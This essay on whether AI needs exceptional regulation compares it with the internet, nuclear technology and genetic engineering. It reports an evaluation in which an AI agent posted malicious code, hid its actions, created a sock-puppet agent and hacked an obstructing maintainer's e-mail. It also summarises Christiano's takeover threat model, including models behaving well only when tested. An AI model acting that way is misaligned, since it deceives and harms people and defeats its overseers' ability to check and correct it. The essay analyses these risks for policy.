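Comparing several technologies is one way to avoid relying on a single case. Vermeer considered AI alongside nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and compared the four older technologies on characteristics that affect how governments can control them.

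| Technology | Safety or security risks | Civilian and military uses | High barriers to competing | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks the early internet may be a best case for a partnership led by the private sector. The US government paid for the research and was an important early customer, but it let engineers define the technology through documents called Requests for Comments, which anyone could read and criticise. In 1995 it handed the network's main backbone to private companies. The government gave up some power by doing so, and the engineers' standards body once refused its request to change the internet's protocols to make lawful wiretaps easier.

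Vermeer would use the internet as a model only for AI that poses minimal risks to human safety and national security. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, he thinks an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might suit it. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the example of genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Vermeer doubts that a similar pause would work for AI unless researchers first agree about the risks. Even many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause ignored it.

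The table's "No" for the internet's risks reflects what people could see at the start. Attackers can now reach hospitals and power grids through the network. A government that chose the internet model because AI looked safe could also underestimate later risks, which are hardest to judge early on, when the choice is made. Vermeer's advice is more useful when applied to one kind of AI at a time. A spam filter may suit the internet model, while a frontier model has more in common with nuclear technology. Once its developer publishes the weights, the frontier model is closer to encryption.

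### What an imperfect analogy can do

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that a bomb is a weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use the comparison and found that it can help even when the technologies differ.

Comparing AI with nuclear technology gives researchers concepts to adapt. Some have turned nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state dares to race for a dominant AI because its rivals could attack the data centres it needs. The history also offers a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan that locks in one country's lead in AI would probably meet a similar response. Radical ideas about AI are also easier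 to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. Hatz adds that we can also learn from where a comparison fails. Inspectors can track uranium but not software, which is one reason so many AI proposals concentrate on chips.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it lowers the standard for an analogy. A concept or a radical precedent can suggest a policy without being evidence that the policy would work. The warnings are stronger evidence, but they apply to AI only if the same cause is present. The Baruch Plan is relevant only if rivals would distrust a new plan for the same reason. Section 230 can serve as such a warning because it is easy to identify the feature of a forum that a chatbot lacks.

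### The differences that matter

Cost is one of the clearest differences between the internet and AI. In 1996 a student could start a website for almost nothing, and Wu (2011) points out in *Is Internet Exceptionalism Dead?* that the internet began as a public, non-commercial research network. Frontier AI, by contrast, comes from a few companies with enormous computing budgets. Governments can find those companies easily, and a rule limited to them won't burden hobbyists. This makes early regulation of frontier AI more practical than early regulation of the web was. But concentration also gives the companies power to resist regulation. Chesterman notes that a small number of them decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards.

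A chatbot's output comes from the company's own system, whereas an internet platform carries the words of millions of strangers. The law has long experience with companies that make harmful things and much less with companies that carry other people's words, so AI is less exceptional than the internet. This favours ordinary liability for AI companies over special protection from it.

AI systems that act on their own are harder to fit into existing law. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the researcher Paul Christiano described an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by Britain's AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user to support its request,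 and hacked the maintainer's e-mail.

Wu writes that the state's power rests largely on the human body's vulnerability to pain and imprisonment. Every internet user had a body, so Barlow was wrong to think that online identities were beyond the state's reach because they lacked one. An AI agent has no body, but for now this matters less than it seems to, since a court can punish the company that runs the agent, and the company can turn it off. The difference would become decisive if an agent could keep running on computers that no responsible person or organisation controlled. This difference favours rules that apply before a system is released. Chesterman would also require every AI system's actions to be traceable to a person, company or state.

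Rapid change makes detailed laws go out of date, which is a reason to be cautious about passing them, but it also makes waiting more harmful. The Yahoo dispute lasted six years, from the French group's first letter to the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case, and the world could tolerate that delay. Governments took about a decade to catch up with the internet, so their success is little evidence that they could do the same with a technology that might become dangerous within a year or two. Fast change is therefore a better argument for regulators who can revise their rules quickly than for a long statute or no rules.

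The greatest difference between AI and the internet is that AI might cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Internet policy could proceed by trial and error, because a court could strike down the indecency rules and Congress could narrow Section 230. No court or legislature could undo a pandemic that AI helped cause. If the danger is real, this favours acting early, even at the risk of some bad rules. The case for acting early therefore depends on how likely the harm is, which we can't estimate from the internet's history.

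### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a version of this argument in the 1990s. Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, was proud that it offered no course in "the law of the horse". Courts decide many cases about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about the law of contracts or injuries. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, made the same objection to internet law at a conference of internet lawyers.

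Easterbrook objected that special subjects hide general principles, and that lawyers know too little about technology to write rules for it. He expected his own knowledge of cyberspace to be out of date in five years, "if not five months". He wanted lawmakers to get intellectual property law right in general and then apply it to computers. Where nobody knew the best arrangement, he thought they should create clear property rights and let people bargain. For example, he suggested auctioning web addresses such as clinton96.org, which satirists had registered before the president's campaign could.

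He also predicted that China would have to follow the international consensus if it wanted to connect to the network. Wu records that by 2010 China was using the phrase "Internet Sovereignty" to mean that foreign technology companies there must obey Chinese law. The mistake lends some support to Easterbrook's warning about lawyers' predictions.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that old laws often depend on facts about the physical world that nobody wrote into them. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but it fails online if the website can't tell. A shopper would notice an employee following her and timing how long she looked at each shelf, and could leave, but a website can track her this way without her knowing. Lessig argued that keeping the law the same in such cases changes what it achieves.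 Legislators can rewrite the law or push programmers to change the software until the law works again.

Lessig worried about governments regulating through software, because such regulation is easy to hide. AOL limited its chat rooms to 23 people, and users probably thought the limit was technically necessary, though someone had chosen it. The details of such regulation also matter. Lessig preferred a browser that signalled to websites only that its user was a child. The alternative was identity certificates for adults, which might also show citizenship and let governments control much more.

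Easterbrook's advice is a sensible place to start, and Lessig's examples show when to depart from it. The test is whether the new technology has removed an unstated fact that a law relies on. In some cases AI has done so, but the law is easy to fix. Chesterman mentions that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and that many countries punish drivers who leave a car unattended. These laws need to be amended for autonomous ships and cars, but that doesn't require a new theory of law.

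Wu asked what the internet is an exception *to*, a question both sides had neglected. He thought the claim that it was an exception to national law had weakened and "may be dead". But he judged it, by a narrow margin, to be exceptional as a way of communicating, because anyone could publish and nobody owned the whole network. He doubted this would last. American radio was open to amateurs in the 1920s, but chains such as NBC increasingly controlled it in the 1930s. He expected the internet's basic engineering to survive and its openness to be more vulnerable, which was a good forecast.

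### Is AI exceptional?

Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, rejects "AI" as a label for what governments should regulate. He sees machine learning as one more application in a digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software. Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* uses three case studies to argue that large-scale machine learning has been present since the internet's rise and provoked the same worries then. In his view, proposals to govern AI separately tend to be unworkable or to require an extraordinary centralisation of power that could backfire on their proponents.

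The warning about power is his best argument, because it would matter even if AI were as dangerous as its critics fear. The argument from continuity is weaker, since the atomic bomb needed new institutions even though chemical explosives came before it. A harm with no close forerunner would also count against him. The agent in the British evaluation may be one, because it invented supporters to win over a person who objected, which computer worms don't do, although they have spread out of their authors' control for decades.

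*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it counts as normal technologies despite their importance. Its main point is that inventing a capability is much faster than putting it to use. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to reorganise them around it. Hospitals and banks also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, which gives institutions time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by familiar means, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting what they can access, and would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have AI.

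Some evidence fits this view. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, as METR had found. But slow adoption by customers does not hold back a company that uses its own models to build better ones, because the company does not have to wait for hospitals, for example, to adopt them. If research inside the laboratories accelerated sharply while the rest of the economy changed slowly, this view would be wrong about the most important case. Agents that regularly got around restrictions on their access would also be evidence against it.

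Christiano thinks something like this is close. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He has changed his mind about the danger, having long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened his lectures by warning of a high risk of "an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be making the decisions and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

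He argues that training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping. A system that pursues scores may behave well only while someone is checking. As systems become much more capable than people, people lose the ability to check them. A powerful system could also turn its opponents against one another. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that the public might not know whether AI, a government or a technology company was to blame. He also told Patel that developers would find it hard to slow down because their security is too weak to stop others from stealing their models or methods. He wants them to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect both.

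Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible, or an average of 21% a year. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. These are one expert's judgments, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Hinton's comparison to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" doesn't help much either. The adult has aims before meeting the child, whereas an AI system gets its aims from training. The comparison therefore assumes that training has failed, which is what Christiano has to prove.

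Waiting a year will not settle the matter. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. Suppose a sceptic gives 2%, and an onlooker starts out trusting the two forecasts equally. If nobody slows down and superintelligence does not arrive within the year, the onlooker should favour the sceptic by only about 60 to 40, whereas its arrival should lead the onlooker to favour Christiano by about 94 to 6.

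Evidence about behaviour could come sooner. Christiano's case would be much weaker if systems became more capable and also deceived people less, including when they had no sign that anyone was testing them. But as he says himself, models can recognise tests and adjust to them, so even though a bad result would confirm his fear, a good one may only show that the model noticed the test. Those who share his view should say in advance what result would reassure them. Looking inside a model, as Goodfire plans to do at OpenAI, may be the best way to get such a result.

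### Why one mistake does not prove another

People have wrongly called the internet an exception to law, which gives some reason to doubt similar claims about AI. But some technologies have been exceptions. In 1946, for example, Congress gave a new commission ownership of all the fissionable material in the United States.

Goldsmith's argument against the regulation sceptics relied on three facts about the internet, not on a general claim that technologies are never exceptional: users and companies were within some state's reach, partial enforcement was usually enough, and the harms resembled ones courts already handled. Companies that sell AI are still within some state's reach. But partial enforcement may not be enough for an engineered virus, and the harm may not resemble those courts already handle. None of the three conditions would hold for a system that had escaped human control.

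The two exceptionalisms also differ on the role of government. Barlow said that governments could not control the internet and had no right to try. Christiano wants governments to slow AI down, which would be pointless if they had no power over the companies that build it. The defeat of Barlow's claim therefore supports Christiano's case and weakens the case of AI exceptionalists who say that regulation is futile or that developers deserve an exemption. It also leaves room for a mixed position, in which ordinary libel law is enough for a chatbot's false accusation but a system that could copy itself onto other people's computers needs its own law.
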